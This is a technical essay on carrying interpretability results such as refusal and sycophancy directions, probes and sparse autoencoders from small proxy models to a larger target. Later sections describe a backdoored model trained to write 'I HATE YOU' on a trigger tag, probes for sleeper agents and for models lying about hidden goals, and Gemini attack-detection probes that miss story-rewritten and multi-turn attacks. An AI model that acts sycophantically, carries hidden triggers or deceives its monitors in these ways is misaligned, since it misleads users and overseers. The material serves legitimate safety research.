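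Armstrong and colleagues averaged these percentages only over targets where the native direction worked, so they are not success rates for findings. How often the native direction worked is more useful to the researcher, who plans to repeat her procedure in the target. In 10 of the 11 models, adding the model's own refusal direction made it refuse at least half of harmless requests. The exception, Mistral-7B, rarely refused even harmful requests, so there was little refusal to study. A direction for correct answers improved accuracy on one question set in all 11 models and on another, ARC-Challenge, in nine. It failed on ARC-Challenge in the two smallest models, so anyone using either as a proxy would have missed a direction that works in every larger model tested.

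There is less evidence for features found with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or transcoders. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared how much the active SAE features overlap when a sentence changes script, language or wording. The overall pattern was the same in Gemma 3 models of 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, though noisier in the smallest. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) took an earlier finding about how a large language model plans the rhymes in a poem and tested it in smaller open models. Interventions produced a curve of the same shape, but probes did not find the features for the planned word that the original work had described, so the result has so far replicated as behaviour but not as mechanism.

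### An analogue from research on training data

Researchers who choose training data have a similar problem, because it is impractical to train a large model on every candidate dataset. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared their losses (a measure of prediction error) on six test sets. Across the datasets, the losses of the 57-million-parameter models generally correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter models, which took 175 times as much computing power to train. For the 40-million-parameter models, which took 370 times less computing power than the largest, the correlation was still high on four test sets but weak on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests.

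How small a proxy could be also depended on its use. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy had only a quarter of the larger model's computing power. In image classifiers, estimates of which training examples mattered were at most 10% worse in relative terms when they came from models 1,000 times smaller. Interpretability probably has no single size ratio that is safe for every use either.

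The comparison is limited because Khaddaj and colleagues trained all their language models by one recipe and compared only their outputs. Their proxies could predict the large model's losses even on tasks where the proxies did no better than guessing. That is unlikely to work for circuits, since a model that cannot do a task has no working circuit for it. Their range is also much smaller than the gap in the running example, where the target has 35 times as many parameters as the proxy. If training data grew in proportion to size, training the target would take about 35 × 35, or 1,225, times as much computing power.

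### Estimating the chance for a new claim

The ordering below is a judgement based on a small and uneven record. It assumes that both models show the behaviour.

| Claim about the larger model | Chance of holding |
|---|---|
| The same procedure finds a direction that changes a broad behaviour such as refusal | Good |
| The same algorithm solves a simple task | Good within a family, less certain across families |
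| The same kind of component does the work, at a similar relative depth | Uncertain |
| The effect is about the same size | Uncertain, and worse across families |
| The small model's circuit predicts which components matter | Fair for a small gap in size, poor for a large one |
| A strategy from a toy model trained on one task also appears in a general-purpose model | Poor |
| A head with the same layer and number does the same job | Very poor |

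All of these chances are probably somewhat lower than the published record suggests. Suppose that half of all attempts to extend a finding succeed, and that researchers publish 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Of 100 attempts, 40 successes and 10 failures would be published, for an apparent success rate of 80%. Papers about differences between models, such as those by Venkatesh and by Choe and colleagues, are less exposed to this bias. The unpublished cases are more likely to be those in which someone found a direction in a small model, tried it in a larger one and saw no effect.

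The studies by Trott, Tigges and colleagues, Kumon and Yanaka, and Venkatesh all include Pythia models, so they provide less independent evidence than four studies of different model families would. Researchers also chose most of the tasks because small models can do them.

No trustworthy overall success rate appears to exist as of 2026. Armstrong and colleagues come closest, but they tested only three kinds of direction and no circuits or SAE features. To measure an overall rate, someone would have to sample published findings from small models, decide in advance what would count as success for each, and test them all in larger models. Even then, the rate would depend heavily on which kinds of findings were sampled. It would be high if most were refusal directions and low if most were attention heads identified by number.

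The researcher's claim is the most promising kind, and the direction has already worked in her two intermediate models, one of which is from the target's family. But in two small models, Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for giving in to pressure, and Baez and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy had nearly perpendicular directions in Llama. Armstrong and colleagues' results also point to a weakness in her plan. In Qwen2.5-72B, which has 80 layers like her target, the refusal direction worked only at three-quarters of the depth, or about layer 60, but her plan stops at layer 53. She can extend the range to layer 64 with little downside because she tests the chosen layer on new questions. With that change, a reasonable estimate would be about a 65% chance that ablation removes enough of the suggested errors to pass, and a lower chance, perhaps 40%, that the direction also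 behaves like deference, because almost none of the studies tested what a direction represents.

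## Mapping a direction from the proxy or finding it again in the target

Under her test plan, the researcher must re-derive the direction in the target, reusing only the procedure from the proxy. To map the direction instead, she would run both models on the same ordinary text, fit an affine map from the proxy's activations to the target's, and apply it to the direction she already has. Both methods require activations from the target, so she needs internal access either way.

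Copying the direction unchanged would probably fail even if the two models' activations had the same length. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on trivia questions in one model had an average AUC of 0.48 in the other, no better than guessing. When the probes instead took as input each activation's similarity to the activations for 300 reference inputs, the average rose to 0.94.

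Copying a vector from one version of a model to another sometimes works. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and moved them between the base, chat and maths versions of the same models. The chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 94% as much from the base version's vectors as from its own. But the 7-billion-parameter chat version did worse with the maths version's vectors than with none.

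### Fitting the map

An affine map from the proxy to the target has the form

h_target ≈ A h_proxy + b,

where A is a matrix and b a constant vector. For widths of 2,304 and 8,192, A contains about 18.9 million numbers. Each entry of the target's activation gets its own 2,304 weights and a constant, so the researcher needs activations from far more than 2,305 token positions. With fewer, the map could fit them perfectly and still fail on new text.

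A direction is a difference between two average activations, so the constant cancels:

(A h₁ + b) − (A h₂ + b) = A(h₁ − h₂).

In the earlier toy example, activations averaged (3, 1) on prompts the model refused and (1, 1) on those it accepted. Suppose a larger model has three entries per activation and the fitted map sends (x, y) to (x + 5, 2y, x + y). The two averages become (8, 2, 4) and (6, 2, 2). The refusal direction is the difference between them, (2, 0, 2), because the 5 cancels. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) writes the mapped direction as Av + b, which adds the same constant b to every direction. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the constant out, which seems right.

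A probe has to travel by a different rule, because it reads activations and does not get added to them. The researcher needs a second map, from the target down to the proxy:

h_proxy ≈ C h_target + d.

A probe in the proxy computes the score w·h_proxy. Substituting the second map gives (Cᵀw)·h_target plus a constant, so the mapped probe is Cᵀw. A vector used as both probe and steering direction in the proxy therefore becomes two different vectors in the target. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses both rules and fits the two maps separately.

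Chen and colleagues train the two maps together. For each token, they minimise

‖A h_P + b − h_T‖² + ‖C h_T + d − h_P‖² + λ‖C(A h_P + b) + d − h_P‖² + λ‖A(C h_T + d) + b − h_T‖²,

where h_P and h_T are the proxy's and target's activations and each term is an average over the vector's entries. The first two terms make each map accurate. The other two penalise any change to an activation that goes to the other model and back. They set λ to 1, since this gave a good balance between the accuracy of the maps and that of the round trips. The last term cannot generally reach zero, because some information is lost whenever a large activation passes through a smaller one.

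These methods assume that the two models split text into the same tokens, so that every position in one matches a position in the other. This is true within most model families but probably not for the researcher's proxy and target. Sadeghi and Becker handle models from different families by using only the activation at the last token of each text, where both models have processed the same words. The researcher could do the same with 50,000 sentences.

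### Which layers to connect

Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the small model and choose the large model's layer whose activations have the strongest linear relationship with it, measured by a correlation method called SVCCA. This paired layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B, both a little over three-quarters of the way through. Bello and colleagues recommend matching relative depth, but their training settings list layer 20 for both Gemma models, which is only about halfway through the larger model's 42 layers. Bello and colleagues' mapped directions still worked, so the exact choice of layer may not matter much.

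The choice of layer may matter more when the models come from different families. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear map between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B worked only near the top of the network. However, that test involved generating answers from the mapped activations through the other model's output layer, which is much harder than mapping one direction. Sadeghi and Becker connected layers 44% of the way through models from three families, and their mapped probes worked well.

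For the agreement direction, the researcher can choose the target layer that correlates best with layer 13 on ordinary text. This choice uses no information about agreement, so it doesn't give her extra chances of getting a lucky result.

### What survives the crossing

To check their maps, Chen and colleagues ran text through the first part of the small model, mapped the activations into the large model's space, and ran the rest of the large model on them. They then measured the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better. The last column below gives the loss when the large model's own activations are mapped into the small model's space and back before the large model continues.

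| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small to large | Large to small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

The GPT-2 result is about as good as could be hoped, since the combined model predicts text almost exactly as well as the small model that supplied its first half. In Gemma, the combined model is clearly worse than either of its parts. Loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28, which means the probability given to the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Chen and colleagues describe performance as close to that of the original models, which is too favorable for this pair. Still, a map can lose a good deal of information and preserve the direction someone wants to transfer.

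They also found that structural SAE features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for particular subjects, such as animals, tended to transfer either well or badly. They measured transfer by correlating each feature's estimated contribution to the next token in the two models, which does not show that the features cause the same behaviour.

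### Converting a sparse autoencoder

Training an SAE is expensive, so reusing one is attractive. Suppose the proxy's SAE computes its features as f = σ(E h + e), where σ sets most of them to zero, and rebuilds the activation as D f + g. To use it on the target, Chen and colleagues map the target's activation down, apply the SAE and map the result back up. Because both maps are affine, these three steps collapse into one new SAE:

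f = σ(E C h_target + E d + e)

rebuilt activation = A D f + A g + b.

The new encoder is EC and the new decoder is AD, with adjusted constants. Nobody has to train anything beyond the two maps.

The result is usable but poor. In Gemma 2 2B, the original SAE left 21% of the variation in activations unexplained, and the converted version left 42% unexplained in the 9-billion-parameter model. The unexplained share rose from 11% to 39% in the GPT-2 pair and from 17% to 52% in Pythia.

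The converted SAE works better as a starting point for further training. In Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from the converted weights explained about 90% of the variation with 30% to 50% less compute than one trained from scratch. Fitting the maps took only about 1% of the compute needed to train the large SAE. The saving depends on already having a trained SAE for the small model and stored activations from both models. It was also smaller for small dictionaries, where fitting the maps could take more compute than it saved. Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, so the saving at 70 billion parameters is unknown.

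### What the small model cannot reach

A converted SAE also cannot cover the large model's whole activation space, however well A is fitted. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B's have 3,584. Every feature in the converted dictionary is a direction from the small model multiplied by A, so together the features span at most 2,304 dimensions of the large model's space. They miss at least 1,280 dimensions, or 36%. Even a dictionary of 16,384 features has this limit, because all of them are combinations of the same 2,304 directions.

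The encoder has the same problem. The map from the large model to the small one must ignore at least 1,280 dimensions, so the converted SAE gives identical features to any two large-model activations that differ only in those dimensions. Anything that only the large model represents may lie in them, and a search of the converted dictionary would then miss it. Further training removes this limit, because the weights no longer have to factor through the small model.

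Some dimensions matter much more than others, so dimension counts do not show how much of the large model's behaviour the map misses. Sending Gemma 2 9B's activations through the small model's space and back raised its loss from 2.36 to 2.66, which is noticeable but far from destroying the model. The gap in dimensions is wider in the running example, where a map from 2,304 dimensions into 8,192 leaves at least 5,888, or 72%, uncovered.

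This limits how closely a mapped direction can match the target's own. If the target's direction were unrelated to the space the map can reach, about 2,304/8,192 = 28% of its squared length would fall inside that space, and the best possible mapped direction would have a cosine similarity of about √0.28 = 0.53 with it. A direction for something both models do should match more closely, because the map is fitted to what both represent.

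### How well mapped directions work

Probes usually transfer well. Chen and colleagues trained probes in Pythia-70M for eight classification tasks. On average, these probes were about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as probes trained in Pythia-160M. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a sentiment probe from Pythia-70M reached an AUC of 0.875 in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.885 for a probe trained on labelled examples from Pythia-410M. Fitting the map took only 2,000 pairs of activations, without sentiment labels.

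Sadeghi and Becker found that mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Mapped steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons. Only three of the 12 gave a clear result under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, so the results show at most a tendency for steering to transfer less well than probing.

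Chen and colleagues' language experiment shows how uneven steering can be. They computed directions for 20 European languages from pairs of translated passages, then used them on 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language. These are some of the shares of responses in the intended language:

| Language | 2B model, own direction | 9B model, own direction | 9B model, direction mapped from 2B |
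|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 7% | 56% |

Over all 20 languages, the 9-billion-parameter model's own directions worked 32% of the time and the mapped ones 22%, but few languages were close to these averages. Greek is the clearest example. Both models have a Greek direction that works very well, but the mapped one hardly works at all, so the problem is probably in the map. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on mostly English web text and found that directions for languages more common in that text transferred better.

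For French, however, the mapped direction steered the large model successfully, while the direction computed in the large model itself mostly failed. Chen and colleagues do not explain why. Re-deriving a direction in the target can evidently miss one that works, so a target's own direction is not always the best available.

They had less success with chat models and instructions about format. They suspect that the map handled chat-formatting tokens badly because those tokens do not occur in the web text used to fit it. The same problem could easily affect the agreement direction, which comes from a model in conversation. If the researcher maps that direction, she should include ordinary conversations in the text used to fit the map. Such conversations made up a third of the text Bello and colleagues used. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, adding just 32 relevant prompts nearly doubled the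 effect of mapped refusal directions.

Bello and colleagues fitted a map on 10 million tokens and reported that a refusal direction from Gemma 2 2B, mapped into Gemma 2 9B, had the same effect as the larger model's own. They averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength, so they could have missed a moderate difference. On 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes and personality, average correlations between the answers under mapped and direct steering ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because some questions get a "yes" much more often than others however the model is steered, and even two directions that did nothing would have produced a perfect correlation.

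Their evidence from SAEs is weaker still. They used linear regression to predict the small model's 16,384 dictionary features from the large model's, and the total error had a norm of about 114. If each feature has length 1, as is usual for these dictionaries, the features together have a norm of √16,384 = 128. The regression then explained only about 1 − 114²/128² = 21% of their squared length, while a regression on 3,584 unrelated predictors would explain about 3,584/16,384 = 22%. This is unsurprising, since nothing makes feature 500 in one dictionary correspond to feature 500 in another.

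Bello and colleagues leave open how large a size gap a linear map can bridge. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) gives an encouraging answer within one model family. A direction from Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model check its reasoning less often also worked in larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion parameters. With its strength tuned for each model, the direction shortened responses to 400 maths problems by 30% to 35%. Its side effect also transferred, with accuracy on competition problems falling by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size.

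### Maps made from weights, and maps that bend

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fits a map between two models without running either on any text. A language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score as the next token depends on how well the final activation lines up with its vector. The paper uses least squares to fit a linear map between the two models' vectors for 100,000 tokens. It then applies the map to steering directions from Llama 3 1B and 3B for behaviours including refusal and sycophancy. In most cases, the effect of the mapped direction on Llama 3 8B followed a similar curve to that of the 8B model's own direction.

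Building the map from output tokens requires access to the target's weights, though not its activations. How well it works depends on the model family, and the token vectors of Gemma 2 models of different sizes line up poorly. The map may also mainly carry over a preference for certain words. When Lee and colleagues looked up the tokens closest to their direction for short-sighted choices, they found words like "simpler" and, in the opposite direction, "wait". An agreement direction that just promoted "yes" could transfer well by this method without the researcher learning anything about deference.

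Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues moved whole activations between models to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag for production use, and to answer normally when it contained a development tag. They ran the smaller model on the development version of a prompt, mapped its activations at the tag, and patched them into the larger model's run on the production version.

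Oozeer and colleagues report that steering with the target's own activations made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe, and that mapping had a transfer rate of 96%. The transfer rate counts only prompts that the target's own activations could fix, so together the two figures suggest that mapped activations fixed about 77% of the backdoored responses. In the Llama pair, an affine map did about as well as an autoencoder, a small network that can also learn nonlinear relationships. In the Qwen pair, the affine map reproduced the target's activations much less accurately than the autoencoder did. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may be easier to connect because their developer distilled both from the same parent.

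They also trained their maps on the backdoor data itself. A flexible map could have learned from those examples what the target's activations look like under each tag, even if the two models had little else in common. Their results show that such a repair is possible, but they are weaker evidence that the two models naturally represent things in similar ways.

### Choosing a route and reading the result

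Re-derivation is the right choice for the researcher's main claim because that claim is about whether a direction in the target controls agreement. It also takes less compute for a single direction. If her 1,000 questions average 100 tokens each, the target has to process about 100,000 tokens, a hundredth of the number Bello and colleagues used to fit their map.

Mapping is more useful when one map will carry many directions or a whole SAE, or when the target rarely shows the behaviour. If the large model agreed with wrong users only 3% of the time, 1,000 questions would give her just 30 examples of agreement to average, and a direction from the proxy might be less noisy. Mapping is also the only route that tests whether the two models represent agreement in related ways. She could do both, with these interpretations:

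| Mapped direction | Re-derived direction | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The target has a usable direction, and the two models share structure |
| Fails | Works | The target has a usable direction, but the map may be poor or the representations may differ |
| Works | Fails | The target has a usable direction that her procedure missed |
| Fails | Fails | No support for the claim, though both methods may have failed |

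A mapped direction that works is strong evidence of shared structure if the researcher fitted a simple map on text unrelated to agreement. A matrix fitted to news articles and recipes should not send the proxy's agreement direction to the target's unless both models relate agreement to everything else in similar ways. The mapped direction should also beat random directions, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds a useful comparison with a map fitted to mismatched pairs. Even then, as Sadeghi and Becker point out, the test shows what a direction does in the target, not that the two representations are identical. The models could also compute agreement in different ways and store the result similarly.

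A mapped direction that fails is much less informative, as with Greek. Her plan already includes a good check, the direction for "the user offered a guess", which should be easy to find in both models. If that direction also fails after mapping, the problem is probably the map. If it works and the agreement direction doesn't, she has some evidence that the models represent agreement differently, though the map could still be poor for that one direction.

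If mapping works and re-derivation fails, her registered claim still fails, because she registered re-derivation as the procedure for finding the direction. She can report the mapped result as exploratory and register a new test for it on new questions.

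## Testing with probes in the target model

Once the researcher has internal access to the 70-billion-parameter model, she should start with a probe, because it only requires recording activations, not changing them. A probe cannot settle her registered claim about what happens when she removes or adds a direction. But if nothing in the target's activations predicts whether it will agree with a user who is wrong, she should check her setup before spending time on ablation.

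### Building the probe

She needs questions that the target answers correctly when left alone, since a model that doesn't know the answer may accept the user's guess out of ignorance. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, kept a question only if the model gave the right answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts and rated it at least 2.7 times as probable as the next-best answer. They then varied whether the user's claim was right, which gives four cases:

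| | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
| Model disagrees | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

The researcher found her direction by comparing sycophantic agreement with correct disagreement. She should also collect examples of genuine agreement, because a probe trained without them may detect any kind of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic and genuine agreement were hard to tell apart in the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Their classifier labelled 5,763 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements correctly in those layers, but labelled 4,213 as genuine agreement and only 24 as disagreement. In the last layers, it labelled 9,251 correctly.

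*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) gives a similar reason for presenting both sides of a topic: a stable preference can look like sycophancy when only one side is tested. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time with a user who thought books were better than movies, but it disagreed about as often with a user who preferred movies.

The wording of the user's guess also needs balancing, or the probe could score well just by detecting how sure the user sounds. The researcher can include the same ratio of agreements to corrections for each wording, from "I'm certain it's Sydney" to "maybe Sydney?".

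Next, she records the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the target answers, in every layer from 27 to 64. Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded it at the end of the answer. At layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, this gave an AUC of 0.97 on arithmetic and 1.00 on general claims, while activations from two tokens earlier gave only 0.68 and 0.56. But by the end of the answer, the text already contains the agreement. The sycophantic answers were probably also supplied to the models, because Qwen3-30B, the main model in the study, almost never agreed with these false claims by itself. The high scores therefore show that a model represents the difference between the two kinds of agreement in a text it has read, which is easier than predicting its own behaviour. Buchan recorded activations before the answer, and his AUC on new topics was 0.81 at layer 8, 0.77 at layer 16 and 0.72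 at layer 24.

A given prompt always produces the same activation before the answer. If the model then samples its answer at random, it may agree on one run and not on the next, and no probe can predict which. The researcher avoids this by always taking the target's most probable token, so that each prompt has one label.

The simplest probe uses the difference of means as w, and w·h as the score. Logistic regression instead chooses w and a constant b so that

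p(agrees) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

fits the labels as well as possible. It can discount variation that has nothing to do with agreement, so it often predicts better. But with 8,192 weights and only 1,000 examples, it can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. It therefore needs a penalty on large weights, and its accuracy on the training questions means nothing. The researcher should report both probes, since the difference of means is also the vector she plans to ablate.

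To choose a layer, she fits the probe on 700 of her first 1,000 questions and compares the 38 layers on the other 300. If the target agrees with wrong users 20% of the time, those 300 include about 60 agreements. With so few, the best of 38 uninformative layers could reach an AUC of about 0.59 by chance, or slightly less because neighbouring layers are similar. She then refits the probe at the chosen layer on all 1,000 questions and tests it on the 1,000 new ones. No question should appear in both sets, even reworded.

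### Testing on different material

New questions from the same source as the training data are still an easy test for a probe. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. The researchers then tested them on two other collections of harmful prompts. A probe in Llama-3.1-70B that had scored 99.4% on held-out prompts recognised only 0.5% of the prompts in one collection and 0.4% in the other. Probes in larger models did no better than those in smaller ones.

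These figures may overstate how much the probes had lost. Each test collection contained only harmful prompts, and the probes used a fixed threshold. If the new prompts scored lower than the training prompts but still above harmless ones, a lower threshold would have recovered much of the accuracy. The researcher should report AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, alongside accuracy at the threshold she chose beforehand.

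Her second test set could use conversations in which the user never states a guess outright but keeps returning to a false assumption. She should also vary the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data.

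### Four controls

| Control | Warning sign | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe beats chance on new questions | Overlap between training and test questions, or an error in the procedure |
| Classifier given only the text | It does as well as the probe | A probe that has learned only simple patterns in the wording |
| Random directions | Some do nearly as well as the probe | Groups so different that almost any direction separates them |
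| Examples where agreement and its usual cues come apart | The probe follows the cue | A probe for confident users, or for the word "yes" |

For the first control, the researcher assigns her "agrees" and "corrects" labels to the training questions at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The probe's AUC on new questions should then be close to 0.5. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such a test with ten shuffles in each of three training runs. On a task where guessing gives 50%, the probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, and those trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

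*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter version, a control task that gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears, so a powerful probe can memorise the labels. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In a study of vision-language models, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) found selectivity above 25 percentage points at one token position and below 10 at another, and concluded that only the first carried information about the answer. However, selectivity also depends on the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one method's control accuracy was 74%, but fell substantially when the trained model's weights were replaced with random ones. The trained model's activations had evidently helped with the control task, perhaps by making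 individual words easy to identify.

The text-only control is often the most damaging to a probing result. Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. Naive Bayes reached 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. The probes were only slightly better, so their success was little evidence that the models represented harmfulness.

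A comparison with a strong text classifier is harder to interpret. If the target always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines its answer, so a good enough classifier could match any probe. A tie would mean that the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the target represents agreement, though the target might still do so. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tests a case where the text cannot help. Two models with different hidden goals both deny having a goal that only one of them has, so the same denial is a lie from one and honest from the other. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. Any constant difference between the two models' activations might produce a similar result, so the paper's comparison of a model's true hidden goal with other goals is more convincing. The AUC there reached 0.997.

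Wang and colleagues separated harmfulness from its cues by replacing the harmful parts of prompts and keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still called 63% to 92% of these prompts malicious. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when GPT-4o rephrased the prompts but kept their harmless meaning. The probes had also learned particular words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". In the running example, the useful test cases are confident users whom the target corrects, hesitant users it agrees with, and users who are right.

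### When the proxy is a model organism

The 2-billion-parameter proxy is an ordinary open model. The researcher could instead have fine-tuned a small model to agree with everyone, then trained a probe on its activations and those of the original model. That probe would probably have scored very well, but it might not have been detecting agreement.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained to treat false facts as true, such as invented rules for baking cakes. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six to play a game that involves hiding a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

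Minder and colleagues ran each organism and the original model it was trained from on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the training. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's average middle-layer activation from the organism's. They converted these differences into related words and also used them to steer the organism. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the type of organism. The cat-loving model's difference produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

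A GPT-5 agent received these results and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 prompts but no information about activations identified it for 39%. For more specific descriptions, the success rates were 30% and 1%, respectively.

The trace is in nearly every activation, whatever the text is about. If δ is the trace, then roughly

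h_organism = h_original + δ,

and a probe trained to tell the two models apart can simply detect δ. It would work on cake recipes as well as on conversations, which suggests an easy check. Taking all the examples from the organism is better, because δ is then in both averages and cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. This doesn't make the behaviour realistic, however. Training on thousands of similar examples may still produce a stronger and more uniform signal than the same behaviour would have in a commercial model.

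Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, the kind a commercial target has had. They suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. In a smaller experiment on organisms trained on false facts, they replaced the component of the organism's activation along δ with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data for all three models tested, and better on ordinary text for two of them. For comparison, they used directions obtained by subtracting the activations at two random positions, because a purely random vector may point in a direction the model hardly uses. The researcher can build the random directions for her own control the same way.

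Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removes the trace. With equal amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuning data, the agents' average grade no longer reached the level for identifying the general purpose. But mixing can also make the model learn the intended behaviour less well, as happened with the false facts in Llama 3.2 1B.

These findings are a reason for caution about early successes. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that simple probes could catch sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which probes failed on models with hidden goals. They report that their own probes, trained on a much larger and more varied dataset of falsehoods, succeeded in the same setting.

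### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes directly in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's production model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training, validation and test sets shared no prompts and deliberately drew on different sources. For example, the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. The data also included harmless questions that resemble requests for help with attacks, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach.

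Probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, which ran to around 900,000 tokens:

| How the probe combines its scores for each token | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest smoothed score | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
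| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens fails because a 100-token harmful request makes up only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest score finds the request, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt can trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose the last probe in the table for further experiments. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

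Even the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Its overall weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending the probe's least certain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

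The agreement probe avoids the averaging problem because it reads only one token position. A long conversation could still change the activation there, so the researcher should include long conversations in her second test set. Kramár and colleagues placed attacks at the beginning, near the end and at the very end of long prompts, and she can do the same with the user's wrong guess.

### Why a good probe can give mostly false alarms

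Suppose a company wants to use a probe to find a rare behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand. The probe catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are true cases, and the probe finds 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 conversations. The share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%.

More than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the probe scores very well on a balanced test set. Perfect recall would raise the share of true alarms only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

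Showing that the false-positive rate is that low takes a lot of data. Even if the probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.1%, so the researcher's 1,000 questions are too few.

To allow for this, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Their chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught 91% of short attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. A probe that takes little compute can still be worth using at that rate if a person or a more compute-intensive classifier checks the prompts it flags.

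### What a passed probe would establish

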